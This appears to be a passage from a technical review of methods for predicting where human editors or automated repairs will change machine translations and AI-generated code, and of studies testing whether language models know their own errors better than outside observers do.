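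| Average precision | DivEMT (edits) | QE4PE (edits) | WMT24 (marked errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variance under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| XCOMET-XXL, labels only | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| XCOMET-XXL, summed probabilities | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| One editor predicting another | – | 0.24 to 0.32 | – |

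Variance under dropout was the best internal signal wherever the researchers could calculate it, which they couldn't do for Aya23 because it has no dropout layers. Signals based on the model's attention (how it weights earlier words) and a measure of how smoothly the network transforms its input from layer to layer performed at or close to chance.

With its default labels, XCOMET did no better than the signals that need no training, although its developers had trained it for this task. On the Italian part of DivEMT, the editor had changed 51% to 60% of the tokens XCOMET marked, but XCOMET found only 26% to 32% of the changed tokens. Sarti and colleagues warn that translators who assume such marks are complete could overlook the remaining errors. With the summed probabilities instead of the default labels, XCOMET came out ahead on all three datasets.

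None of these methods predicts edits well. Even with an ideal cut-off, the best version of XCOMET reached an F1 of 0.55 on DivEMT, while marking every token would have given about 0.50.

### How much editors disagree

In QE4PE, six people edited the same Italian drafts, but one changed 6% of the tokens and another changed 22%. For Dutch, the shares ranged from 7% to 34%.

One sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. NLLB translated the idiom literally, as making an extra jump ("fare un salto in più"). One editor used an Italian idiom about somersaults, another wrote of taking an extra step, and a third asked why iPhone users struggle so much. These editors agreed that the jump was wrong but differed on the rest of the sentence. One replaced the opening "Quindi" ("so") with the near-synonym "Allora", and the editor who mentioned iPhone users also rewrote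 the opening. The variance under dropout was highest at the first part of "salto" ("jump") and close to zero at the opening.

Sarti and colleagues use agreement between editors as a human standard for the task. They used each editor's changes to predict those of the other five, and the average precision ranged from 0.24 to 0.32. XCOMET scored 0.33, slightly above the best editor, but this does not show that it finds errors better than professionals do.

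One technical reason is that an editor either changes a word or leaves it, so the editor's "forecasts" have only two levels, while XCOMET can rank every word. For a two-level predictor, average precision is roughly recall × precision + (1 − recall) × base rate, because the unmarked words are in no particular order. When XCOMET's forecasts were also reduced to two levels, using the cut-off that gave the best F1, it scored 0.37. The editors averaged 0.41, with a range of 0.34 to 0.47, while the best internal signal reached 0.34 and chance was 0.27.

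The other reason is that the labels mark the words an editor changed, which are not always the wrong ones. If every word had the invented rates of the adjective in the previous section, 10% of words would be wrong, and an editor would change 60% of the wrong words and 15% of the correct ones. That is 19.5% of all words, close to the 17% in QE4PE. A perfect detector would mark every wrong word and no others. Its precision against one editor's changes would be 0.60, but its recall would be 0.31, because only 60 of the editor's 195 changes per thousand words fall on wrong words. Its average precision would therefore be 0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.195, or about 0.32. A second editor's changes, made with the same habits, would score 0.22 as predictions of the first editor's.

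A score of about 0.3 against a single editor could therefore come from a program that identifies the errors perfectly, or from one that models editors' tastes well and their mistakes poorly. Agreement between editors measures how well one person's edits predict another's. It doesn't limit how well a program can detect errors, and a program that reaches the same level of agreement may not have detected any.

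### Pooling the editors

Because six editors revised the same draft, Sarti and colleagues could also count how many of them changed each token, instead of only labeling it "changed" or "kept". They measured the rank correlation between these counts and each predictor's scores for every combination of one to six editors. All the correlations they plotted rose as they added editors. The correlation for variance under dropout rose more steeply than those for other strong predictors, and exceeded the correlation for XCOMET's default labels when the counts included enough editors.

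Some increase is expected for any predictor related to edit likelihood, because the count over six editors is a less noisy measure of how likely people are to change a word than a single editor's decision. It is still unclear why the internal signals are related to edit likelihood.

Uncertainty measures might predict edits because they respond to real faults. A mistranslated idiom is hard for the model, so its probabilities are unstable there, and most editors change it. The Google Maps sentence fits this account. So do the WMT24 results, where entropy had twice the average precision of chance at identifying errors that annotators had marked. Sarti and colleagues emphasise a different explanation, suggesting that the model's uncertainty may predict disagreement between annotators. Where a phrase has many acceptable translations, the model spreads its probability over them, and some editors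 replace the model's choice with their own.

We cannot use the correlations to decide between these explanations, because both kinds of word have a higher edit likelihood than an ordinary correct word. Adding editors does not remove the tastes they share. With the invented rates from the previous section, six editors would make an average of 1.2 changes to the adjective and 0.7 to the operator, even though the operator is four times as likely to be wrong. With sixty editors, the adjective would be even more likely to receive more changes than the operator.

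One could test the explanations by comparing words that three of the six editors changed with words that all six changed. A signal that responded only to disagreement should be highest at three, where disagreement is greatest, while one that responded to faults should keep rising up to six. A rank correlation over all tokens is weak evidence either way, because most tokens were changed by one editor or none. For now, the WMT24 results are better evidence than the pooled edits that the signals respond to faults, but they do not cover variance under dropout, the internal signal that best predicted the edits.

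Pooling has a clearer benefit for evaluation. With one editor's labels, the 95% confidence intervals of the best predictors largely overlapped, so choosing a different editor could have changed their ranking. Sarti and colleagues recommend that future tests include several sets of labels.

### Do predictors find edits or errors more easily?

The raw scores are much higher for edits than for marked errors, but so are the base rates. Two common ways of adjusting for the base rate give opposite results. One divides the average precision by the base rate. The other takes the gain over the base rate as a share of the largest possible gain. The figures below are derived from Sarti and colleagues' results.

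| | DivEMT (edits) | QE4PE (edits) | WMT24 (marked errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, multiple of base rate | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| XCOMET-XXL, multiple of base rate | 1.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Entropy, share of possible gain | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| XCOMET-XXL, share of possible gain | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Marked errors look easier to find than edits when compared by the multiples, but harder when compared by the shares. The multiples for WMT24 are also imprecise, because a base rate that rounds to 0.05 could be anything from 0.045 to 0.055.

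On all three datasets, XCOMET with summed probabilities beats entropy, and entropy beats chance, so methods that find edits also find marked errors to some extent. XCOMET's lead is largest on WMT24, where its average precision is 1.6 times that of entropy, compared with 1.2 times on DivEMT. One would expect this because XCOMET learned from marked errors and not from edits.

The base rates also don't show how much editing is a matter of taste. Editors changed 34% of the tokens in DivEMT, while annotators marked 5% in WMT24, but mBART-50 is much smaller and older than Aya23 and probably made more mistakes. The texts and most of the languages also differ. Measuring the role of taste would require both kinds of label on the same drafts, as with the sentence about the Serbian troops.

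## Experiments that predict edits to generated code

Edits that correct errors are easier to distinguish from edits made for taste in programs than in translations, because anyone can run a program. If a program fails its tests and a small change makes it pass, the change probably corrected an error. Gros and Devanbu took their labels from such repairs. R-U-SURE, the earlier system by Johnson and colleagues, took its labels from ordinary source files, where the two kinds of edit are still mixed. But R-U-SURE introduced an approach that Gros and Devanbu also tested, in which a model writes several versions of the same program to see where they differ.

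### Other samples as programs the user might want

A programmer who asks for a completion usually has a particular program in mind, and the model can only guess which. R-U-SURE (Johnson et al.) has the model complete the same file many times and treats each completion as a program the user might have wanted. It shows the user the most probable one, with some tokens marked UNSURE and the rest SURE. It looks for the marks with the highest average utility over the samples, where utility roughly measures how much the marked suggestion would help someone who wanted that sample.

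In the basic version, each token of the suggestion earns or loses points depending on what the user does with it:

| | User keeps the token | User deletes the token |
|---|---|---|
| SURE | 1 | −1 |
| UNSURE | 0.7 | −0.3 |

A token that the user keeps earns fewer points if it was marked UNSURE, because the user has spent time checking it. A token that the user deletes loses fewer points if it was marked, because the mark showed the user where to look. Code that the user has to add does not affect the score. If the user keeps a token with probability k, leaving it SURE earns k − (1 − k) = 2k − 1 points on average, while marking it UNSURE earns 0.7k − 0.3(1 − k) = k − 0.3. Marking earns more when k is below 0.7, so a token should be marked if the user is more than 30% likely to change it.

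For example, the model's five samples for the three-token suggestion "n >= 0" might be "n >= 0" twice, "n > 0" twice and "n >= 1" once.

| Token | Samples that keep it | Average points if SURE | Average points if UNSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| >= | 3 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The best choice is to mark only the operator, which gives a total of 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.9. Marking nothing gives 1.8 and marking everything gives 1.5.

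One can decide token by token here because it is obvious which tokens correspond. It isn't obvious in an example from Johnson and colleagues, where the suggestion is "a b c" and the user wants "a c b d". Since b and c have swapped places, the user can keep one of them but has to delete and retype the other. With no marks, the utility is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Marking either b or c raises it to 1.7, because the user can then delete the marked one, but marking both lowers it to 1.4. The best mark for b therefore depends on the mark for c, and a long suggestion has too many combinations to try them all. R-U-SURE finds the best marks for each sample separately, then adjusts the points until every sample has the same marks. This gave a provably optimal set of marks in over 85% of cases and took between a second and a minute per suggestion.

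The version in the experiments also accounts for the structure of code. For example, it can't mark an opening bracket without also marking the matching closing bracket. It adds a penalty for every place where the user has to start editing, and it can mark places where code is probably missing.

### How well R-U-SURE located edits

Johnson and colleagues built 45,000 test cases from Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files that the model had not seen. They cut each file off at some point and had a 5-billion-parameter model write 31 completions. They simulated edits rather than collecting them from people. The file's real continuation stood for the program the user wanted, and a token in a completion counted as edited if it had no match there. A correct completion would therefore count as partly edited if it used different variable names or solved the problem in another way.

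| | Edited code marked | Unedited code left unmarked | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-SURE | 86% | 62% | 72 |
| Mark tokens with probability below 0.7 | 64% | 65% | 64 |
| Mark everything after total probability falls below 0.5 | 89% | 27% | 42 |
| Mark as much as possible | 91% | 7% | 13 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Johnson and colleagues call it an F1 score, but it is not comparable to the F1 scores in the translation experiments, which use the standard combination of precision and recall.

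The second row shows the best of the three token-probability thresholds tested. It does worse than R-U-SURE partly because an improbable choice makes later repetitions of it probable. If the model picks an unusual name for a variable, only the first use of the name has a low probability, but a user who wants a different name has to change every use. Comparing whole samples catches this, since other samples use other names throughout.

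R-U-SURE's advantage is much smaller on the measure it was designed to maximise. Compared with marking everything SURE, it raised utility by 84.4 points per suggestion, while marking as much as possible UNSURE raised it by 81.8. Completions often differed so much from the real file that marking nearly everything UNSURE was a good policy.

The method also assumes that the model's samples accurately represent what users want. On the same scale, Johnson and colleagues calculated an average utility of 113.8 using the samples and 84.4 using the real files, so the samples resembled the suggestion more than the real code did. R-U-SURE would not mark a mistake that appears in every sample, because it would treat the repetition as agreement.

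### Labels from repairs

Gros and Devanbu began with 1,775 programming problems from four public collections. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ require short, self-contained functions, and LiveCodeBench has problems from programming competitions. RepoCod is the most realistic, with functions from popular GitHub projects. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, each wrote one program per problem. The last two columns are approximations based on the published counts.

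| | Problems | Solved by GPT-4o | Solved by Qwen | GPT-4o's tokens changed | Qwen's tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 85% | 68% | 2% | 6% |
| MBPP+ | 356 | 77% | 70% | 17% | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 | 34% | 21% | 28% | 40% |
| RepoCod | 200 | 24% | 16% | 49% | 56% |

GPT-4o failed on 953 problems. The two repairing models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, fixed 434 of the failed programs, and Gros and Devanbu labeled another 112 by comparing them with a reference solution. They left out the remaining 407, along with 420 of Qwen's 1,167 failures. Nearly all of the excluded programs were for LiveCodeBench, which has no reference solutions. That left 1,368 programs by GPT-4o and 1,355 by Qwen.

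Using machine repairs instead of human edits removes most of the influence of taste, because a program that passes its tests gets no edits, however ugly it is, and the repairing models were told to change as little as possible. It also removes the problem of overlooked mistakes, at least for mistakes that tests reveal. For those that the models could repair, edit likelihood and error probability are therefore nearly the same.

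The labels count anything the tests don't check as correct, including security holes, misleading comments and mistakes in untested cases. A person might fix any of these, perhaps only after the code has been merged. The labels also leave out programs that nobody could repair, which may well contain the hardest faults. The experiment therefore measures how well a predictor can find tested, repairable faults when it has unusually clean labels. It doesn't test whether a predictor could learn as much from human edits, which would be noisier.

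Independent work by Klassert (2026), *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, gives some idea of how accurate such labels are. It used the same approach on LiveCodeBench programs by two newer open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In a manual check of 100 labelled programs, the labels matched the location of the bug in nearly 90%. But a single model wrote all the repairs, and Klassert accepted the first one that passed instead of the smallest, warning that some repairs rename variables or restructure code unnecessarily. In the Qwen3-Coder programs that failed and were then repaired, the repairs marked 42% of lines as faulty, which suggests that many repairs were far from minimal.

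### Four ways to forecast a repair

Gros and Devanbu compared four methods for estimating the probability that the repair would keep a given token or line.

**Token probability** is the probability the model gave each token when generating the code. A line's value is the lowest probability of any token in it.

**Multisampling** is a simpler method related to R-U-SURE. The model generates the main program at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. It then generates five more programs at temperature 0.8, which allows more variety. If three of the five contain a given token of the main program, that token gets a probability of 3/5. Unlike R-U-SURE, multisampling doesn't search for the best set of marks, and it gives each token a probability instead of only a mark.

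In **self-rating**, the model that wrote the program reviews it and gives the probability that each line is correct and will stay unedited. The model can reason first, and GPT-4o's responses averaged 432 tokens.

A **probe** is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Here it predicts whether the repair kept a token. Gros and Devanbu took the activations from a middle layer of the network and compressed them to 32 numbers per token. For a whole line, the probe takes the highest value of each of the 32 numbers across the line's tokens and converts these values into a probability by logistic regression. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

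Researchers can also use a probe on text that another model wrote, by running the text through the probed model. This is the only way to probe GPT-4o's programs, because OpenAI doesn't release the model's activations. Gros and Devanbu therefore probed two Qwen models on both sets of programs. The 7B model, which has 7 billion parameters, had written half of the programs, and the 0.5B model had written none. They trained each probe on four fifths of the programs and tested it on the rest, using five different splits so that each program was in the test set once.

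The table gives the Brier skill scores for lines. "Rescaled" means after Platt scaling.

| | GPT-4o, raw | GPT-4o, rescaled | Qwen, raw | Qwen, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | −0.34 | 0.03 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Multisampling | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Self-rating | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the 0.5B model | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Probe on the 7B model | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

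Raw token probabilities predict edits less accurately than always guessing the base rate. For Qwen, their squared error is more than twice as large. Rescaling the probabilities corrects this but leaves them barely better than the base rate, because they rank the lines poorly to begin with. The area under the ROC curve is 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

Self-rating fails in a different way, through poor calibration. GPT-4o ranked the lines nearly as well as the 0.5B probe did, with an area of 0.75 against 0.76, but even after rescaling, its ratings had a calibration error of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the probes. On this evidence, the ratings identified suspect lines fairly well but did not reliably show how likely each line was to be wrong. Self-rating is still the closest method here to self-knowledge as defined earlier, because it is the only one in which the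 model itself states where it is wrong.

Studies published in 2026 mostly support these findings about the weaker methods, though they evaluate whole programs or revisions. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compares five methods and finds that those needing only one pass through the model correlate weakly with correctness. It also finds that small models' statements of confidence are unreliable, much like Qwen's self-ratings. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on revising existing code. Of the five confidence scores they tried, the lowest token probability in a revision worked best. It did better than the average over all tokens, probably because a revision depends on a few decisions and most of its tokens are routine. Gros and Devanbu also used the lowest probability, so averaging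 doesn't explain their poor result for token probability.

The methods also differ in how much time and labelled data they need. Multisampling multiplies the number of programs a model has to write, although it can write them in parallel. Self-rating can't begin until the program is finished. A probe on the generating model adds very little time, and a small outside model can run on the programmer's own computer. A probe needs the most labelled data, but Gros and Devanbu got their results with a little over a thousand programs per model. They had a practical reason to care about speed, because the study that motivated their work found that programmers finished tasks faster when they saw predicted edits. A follow-up with the software company JetBrains, *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* by Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, reports that professional developers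 preferred colour-coded indicators of reliability to numbers.

### Recognising hard problems or locating faults

A method with a skill score of 0.2 or 0.3 may still be unable to tell a faulty line from the correct line next to it. The share of GPT-4o's tokens that changed ranges from 2% on HumanEval+ to 49% on RepoCod, so a forecaster can get some skill just by recognising what kind of problem a program solves. Based on the approximate rates in the earlier table, a forecaster that gave every token its collection's average rate would get a token-level score of about 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for Qwen. The 7B probe's token-level scores, after rescaling, were 0.17 and 0.25.

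Knowing which programs failed would help even more. About 45,000 of the 152,000 tokens in GPT-4o's programs changed, all of them in failed programs, which contain roughly 100,000 tokens. A forecaster that knew only which programs had failed could give each token in those programs a 45% chance of changing and every other token a 0% chance. Its skill score would be about 0.2, higher than any of the methods reached for GPT-4o's tokens.

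A score pooled over all programs can't rule out that the probes only recognise bad programs. A better test is to rank the lines within each program known to be faulty. Klassert did this with probes on the two models that had written the programs. The line ranked first was faulty in 62% of Qwen3-Coder's programs, compared with 38% for a random ranking. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 49% and 19%. At least one of the top three lines was faulty in 81% of Qwen3-Coder's programs, but a random ranking reached 59% because so many of the lines counted as faulty.

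The activations contain information about where a fault is, but more about whether there is one. On LiveCodeBench, Klassert's probes separated correct programs from incorrect ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.87 for GPT-OSS-20B. For lines pooled from correct and incorrect programs, the area was between 0.72 and 0.76. Klassert concludes that a tool should first identify the programs that are likely to be wrong, then rank the lines in them.

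### An outside model does nearly as well

The 0.5B model had no access to the 7B model's internal computation, and Gros and Devanbu report that it could solve almost none of the problems itself. But a probe on the 0.5B model reached a skill score of 0.31 on lines of code written by the 7B model, compared with 0.33 for a probe on the 7B model. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.82 and 0.83, respectively.

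Even the small difference may come from model size rather than self-knowledge, since the 7B model is fourteen times larger and larger models tend to give better probes. On GPT-4o's programs, which neither Qwen model wrote, the 7B probe led by 0.03, slightly more than its lead of 0.02 on the 7B model's own programs. If the 7B model's activations contained special information about its own mistakes, the lead would probably be bigger on its own programs. For tokens, the lead was 0.03 on GPT-4o's programs and 0.04 on the 7B model's own, a difference too small to mean much.

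A likely explanation is that most of the evidence of a fault, such as a clumsy loop or a mismatch between two variables, is in the text, where any capable reader can find it. The probe can also learn which kinds of program tend to fail without being able to write them. Separate detectors have worked in other studies. Rozanov (2026), in *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, trained a lightweight model to mark buggy lines and reports results comparable to those of agents that reason at length about each file. *CoHalLo* (2025) probes a detection model, fine-tuned on manually labelled examples, to find the faulty lines in AI-written code.

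This result suggests that a small model could check the work of a much larger one, which would help overseers. It is less encouraging for the idea that a model has private information about its errors that training could bring out. Both conclusions call for caution because the two Qwen models belong to one family and probably learned from similar data, so the small one may share some of the large one's tendencies. Gros and Devanbu also compared only one model with one outside model, and other researchers have tested privileged access more directly.

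Stronger models may be harder to check. Both probes had lower skill on GPT-4o's programs than on Qwen's, and Gros and Devanbu suggest this is largely because Qwen makes more frequent and possibly more obvious mistakes. They ran the experiment in 2025, when neither model was quite at the frontier, and both are far behind it now.

### Datasets left out of training

The results so far come from probes trained on programs from the same four collections as the test programs. Gros and Devanbu also trained probes on three collections and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the rescaled skill scores for lines, with multisampling and self-rating for comparison.

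| | Multisampling | Self-rating | Probe, 0.5B | Probe, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's programs** | | | | |
| HumanEval+ | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MBPP+ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| RepoCod | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Qwen's programs** | | | | |
| HumanEval+ | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| MBPP+ | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
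| RepoCod | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The probes lose most of their skill. On GPT-4o's programs, their scores fall from about 0.2 to between 0 and 0.08. Gros and Devanbu single out RepoCod as the worst case. It has the lowest scores for lines in Qwen's programs (0.04 and 0.01), but on GPT-4o's programs the lowest scores are for HumanEval+, which has only 24 faulty programs. RepoCod matters most in practice because it is closest to the code programmers work on.

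Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Each collection's baseline is now its own base rate, so a probe gets no credit for predicting that RepoCod programs fail more often than HumanEval+ ones. But rescaling helps the probes, because it uses labelled programs from the collection that was supposed to be new. Without rescaling, the 7B probe has negative skill on all four collections of GPT-4o's programs. A developer who applied such a probe to a new kind of code without collecting labels would get worse forecasts than by guessing the base rate.

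The left-out collections also complicate the comparison between the two Qwen models. On Qwen's programs, the 7B probe is ahead by 0.12 on HumanEval+ and by 0.06 on MBPP+. On GPT-4o's programs it has no such lead, and it is behind by 0.06 on MBPP+. This pattern would be expected if the 7B model had some information about its own mistakes that carries over to new problems better than what another model learns about them. But the two probes tie on LiveCodeBench, the largest collection, and the 0.5B probe is ahead on RepoCod, although Gros and Devanbu write that the 7B probe always did better on Qwen's programs. The evidence for privileged access is therefore weak, though stronger than the pooled scores suggest.

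Self-rating is strong on the short, artificial problems and has almost no skill on RepoCod. Multisampling shows the opposite pattern. Gros and Devanbu suggest that this is because the models were trained on GitHub code, so variation between their samples reflects what they have and haven't learned about it. Multisampling's high score on RepoCod could also partly reflect differences in wording that the repairs were meant to exclude. More than half of RepoCod's labels for faulty programs came from reference solutions, because the repairing models often failed. Comparison with a reference marks every difference in wording as a change, and multisampling is good at predicting where another programmer would have written something else.

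One could avoid that by comparing what the samples do instead of how they are written. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines three signals: the entropy of the model's token predictions, whether the code agrees with an outline of the algorithm, and whether several programs behave alike when run. Across five models, the combination had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.776, compared with 0.696 for the best method borrowed from ordinary text. But it gives only one score per program, so users can't tell from the score which line to check.

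Klassert also found that realistic tasks are difficult for probes. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that call for widely used Python libraries. With the benchmark's standard short instructions, probes that judged whole programs reached areas of only 0.64 to 0.73, even when they had trained on BigCodeBench itself. Probes trained on LiveCodeBench reached 0.58 to 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Probes trained on BigCodeBench did better on LiveCodeBench, at 0.73 to 0.82, but still fell short of probes trained on LiveCodeBench itself. Training on one kind of code therefore helps a probe judge another kind, but not as much as training on the kind it will judge.

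### From code to prose

If a probe detects a general sign of error, it might also work on ordinary text. Gros and Devanbu tested this on 1,200 samples from HaluBench, a set of questions and answers in which some answers contain hallucinations, meaning plausible but false or unsupported statements. Their probe on the 0.5B model was trained only on GPT-4o's programs and their repairs, and it gave one probability for each answer.

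The probe ranked a correct answer above a hallucinated one 72% of the time. Its probabilities were overconfident, but rescaling them on labelled HaluBench answers gave a skill score of 0.07. This is about as good as its results for lines of GPT-4o's code from collections it had not trained on. Probes on later layers transferred less well, perhaps because those layers specialise in predicting the next token.

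The probe scores each answer as a whole, so the experiment shows that it can detect errors in prose but not that it can locate them. The need for rescaling also limits the probe's use. Code was attractive as training data because tests make it easy to label, whereas the labels for HaluBench had to come from another source.

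## Tests of whether a model knows its own errors better than an outsider

A model has *privileged access* to its errors if it has information about them that an observer who sees only its prompts and output lacks. A probe on a small outside model found faults in a larger model's code almost as well as a probe on the larger model itself, so a model's errors can be predictable even without privileged access.

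Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1847. An observer might doubt the date because the model often gets dates wrong, or because the observer knows the right one. A third reason for doubt would be that the model picked the date from several that seemed about equally likely instead of recalling it, but an observer can't tell this from the sentence. A predictor that finds wrong dates could be relying on any of these three reasons. To show that a model has privileged access to its own errors, a test must give an outsider the same external evidence and find that the outsider predicts the errors less accurately.

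### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They recorded a model's responses to short prompts, then trained the model to answer questions about those responses without producing them. For example, a model might continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo". It would then be trained to answer "o" when asked for the second character of its response to that prompt. Other questions covered whether its response would be an even number and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

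The researchers then trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour. They used six datasets for training and six others for testing.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other could. If one were simply the better learner, it would have predicted both models better. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

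Two further experiments support the result. The training examples gave only the model's most probable response, yet models trained to predict themselves learned roughly how probable the alternatives were. On one task, the average gap between the frequencies Llama predicted for its own responses and the actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 after this training. GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, had a gap of 21.3. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Its predictions then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%.

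The ability was narrow. The models could not predict the third word of a response or the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also did not consistently improve their performance on less similar tests of self-knowledge.

A model could predict its own answers perfectly and still not know its errors, because it can foresee answering "B" without any sign that B is wrong. Binder and colleagues suspect that the models work out their response internally and then read the requested property from it. If so, the models' advantage is in predicting output that nobody has seen yet. An editor always has the draft, and an outside model can be given it too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this stricter condition by asking a model whether it wrote a sentence at a high or low sampling temperature and giving other models the same prompt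 and sentence to judge.

### Later results on self-prediction

Two later studies did not find this advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured records and asked them to predict their behaviour in new evaluations. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records.

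*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite in a different setting. It measured how much explanations of a model's answers help other models predict its behaviour. The model's own explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. The Gemma 3 models showed this advantage without producing a written reasoning trace, though access to a trace could account for some of it in other models.

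It is also unclear how a model predicts its own behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models do, but argues that this does not show awareness of their own processing. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes privileged access from "second-order computation", which roughly means monitoring the process behind an answer instead of retrieving a stored fact about oneself. The difference would matter for catching errors, because a stored fact such as "I often get dates wrong" applies equally to every date, while monitoring could identify the date the model guessed.

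### The same test for right and wrong answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the comparison to errors. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which questions each of the two models would get right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Seeing only the questions, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2% accuracy. This tie is weak evidence, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects.

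A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models, including its own, was better at judging Qwen3-8B's answers than a version trained only on Qwen3-8B's record, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.867 against 0.835. The first version saw about eight times as many examples, so the result does not rule out that a model has private information about its own errors. It does suggest that records of other models' mistakes help more than any special access a model has to its own.

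Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that tests like this miss privileged access because models mostly fail on the same questions. They trained probes on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict from a question alone whether a given model would answer it correctly. Over all questions, a probe on another model usually did as well as a probe on the model itself. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on another model could succeed by detecting signs that the model it was trained on would answer correctly.

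The researchers therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The model's own probe was now consistently better on factual questions but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage grew from the early-to-middle layers onward, which Ashuach and colleagues link to memory retrieval. This fits the bridge example, since an outsider can see that a calculation is hard but not whether a model remembers a date.

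The advantage is small, however. Ashuach and colleagues found that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. In an extended comparison that included a 32B model, the areas under the ROC curve differed by at most 0.034 when averaged over layers. The published figures imply that the models' own probes scored about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions, which is close to chance. The selection of questions also handicaps the outside probe, because anything it has learned about its own model's success now leads to wrong predictions about the other model.

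### Gnosis

*Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a small network of about 5 million parameters that estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct. Gnosis reads the model's final-layer activations and its attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every other, and compresses both to a fixed size before producing a single probability. The model itself stays unchanged.

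Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate version for each of five open-weight models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions. A program labelled each answer by comparing it with the known solution, so the labels record errors rather than edits, but they don't show where a solution went wrong.

Gnosis predicted whether the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, had answered competition mathematics problems correctly with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 and a Brier skill score of 0.59, compared with 0.79 and 0.25 for the entropy of the model's token predictions. A probe on only the final answer token had an area of 0.86, so the rest of the solution contains useful evidence. Gnosis was also close to its full accuracy when given only the first 40% of an answer.

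Ghasemabadi and Niu also report that Gnosis beats much larger outside judges, but it did not beat them in every test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.90 to Gnosis's 0.87 on trivia answers by Qwen3 1.7B, and 0.92 to 0.85 on mathematics answers by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. The comparison was also uneven, because Gnosis had trained on labelled answers from the model it was judging and the outside judges had not.

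Another Gnosis experiment tests a fairer outsider, the version of Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B, on answers by larger Qwen3 models. Activations differ in size between these models, so the small model presumably processed the larger one's answer while Gnosis used the small model's activations. The table gives areas under the ROC curve for answers by the 4B "Thinking" model.

| | Mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
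|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis on the 4B model itself | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gnosis on the 1.7B model | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
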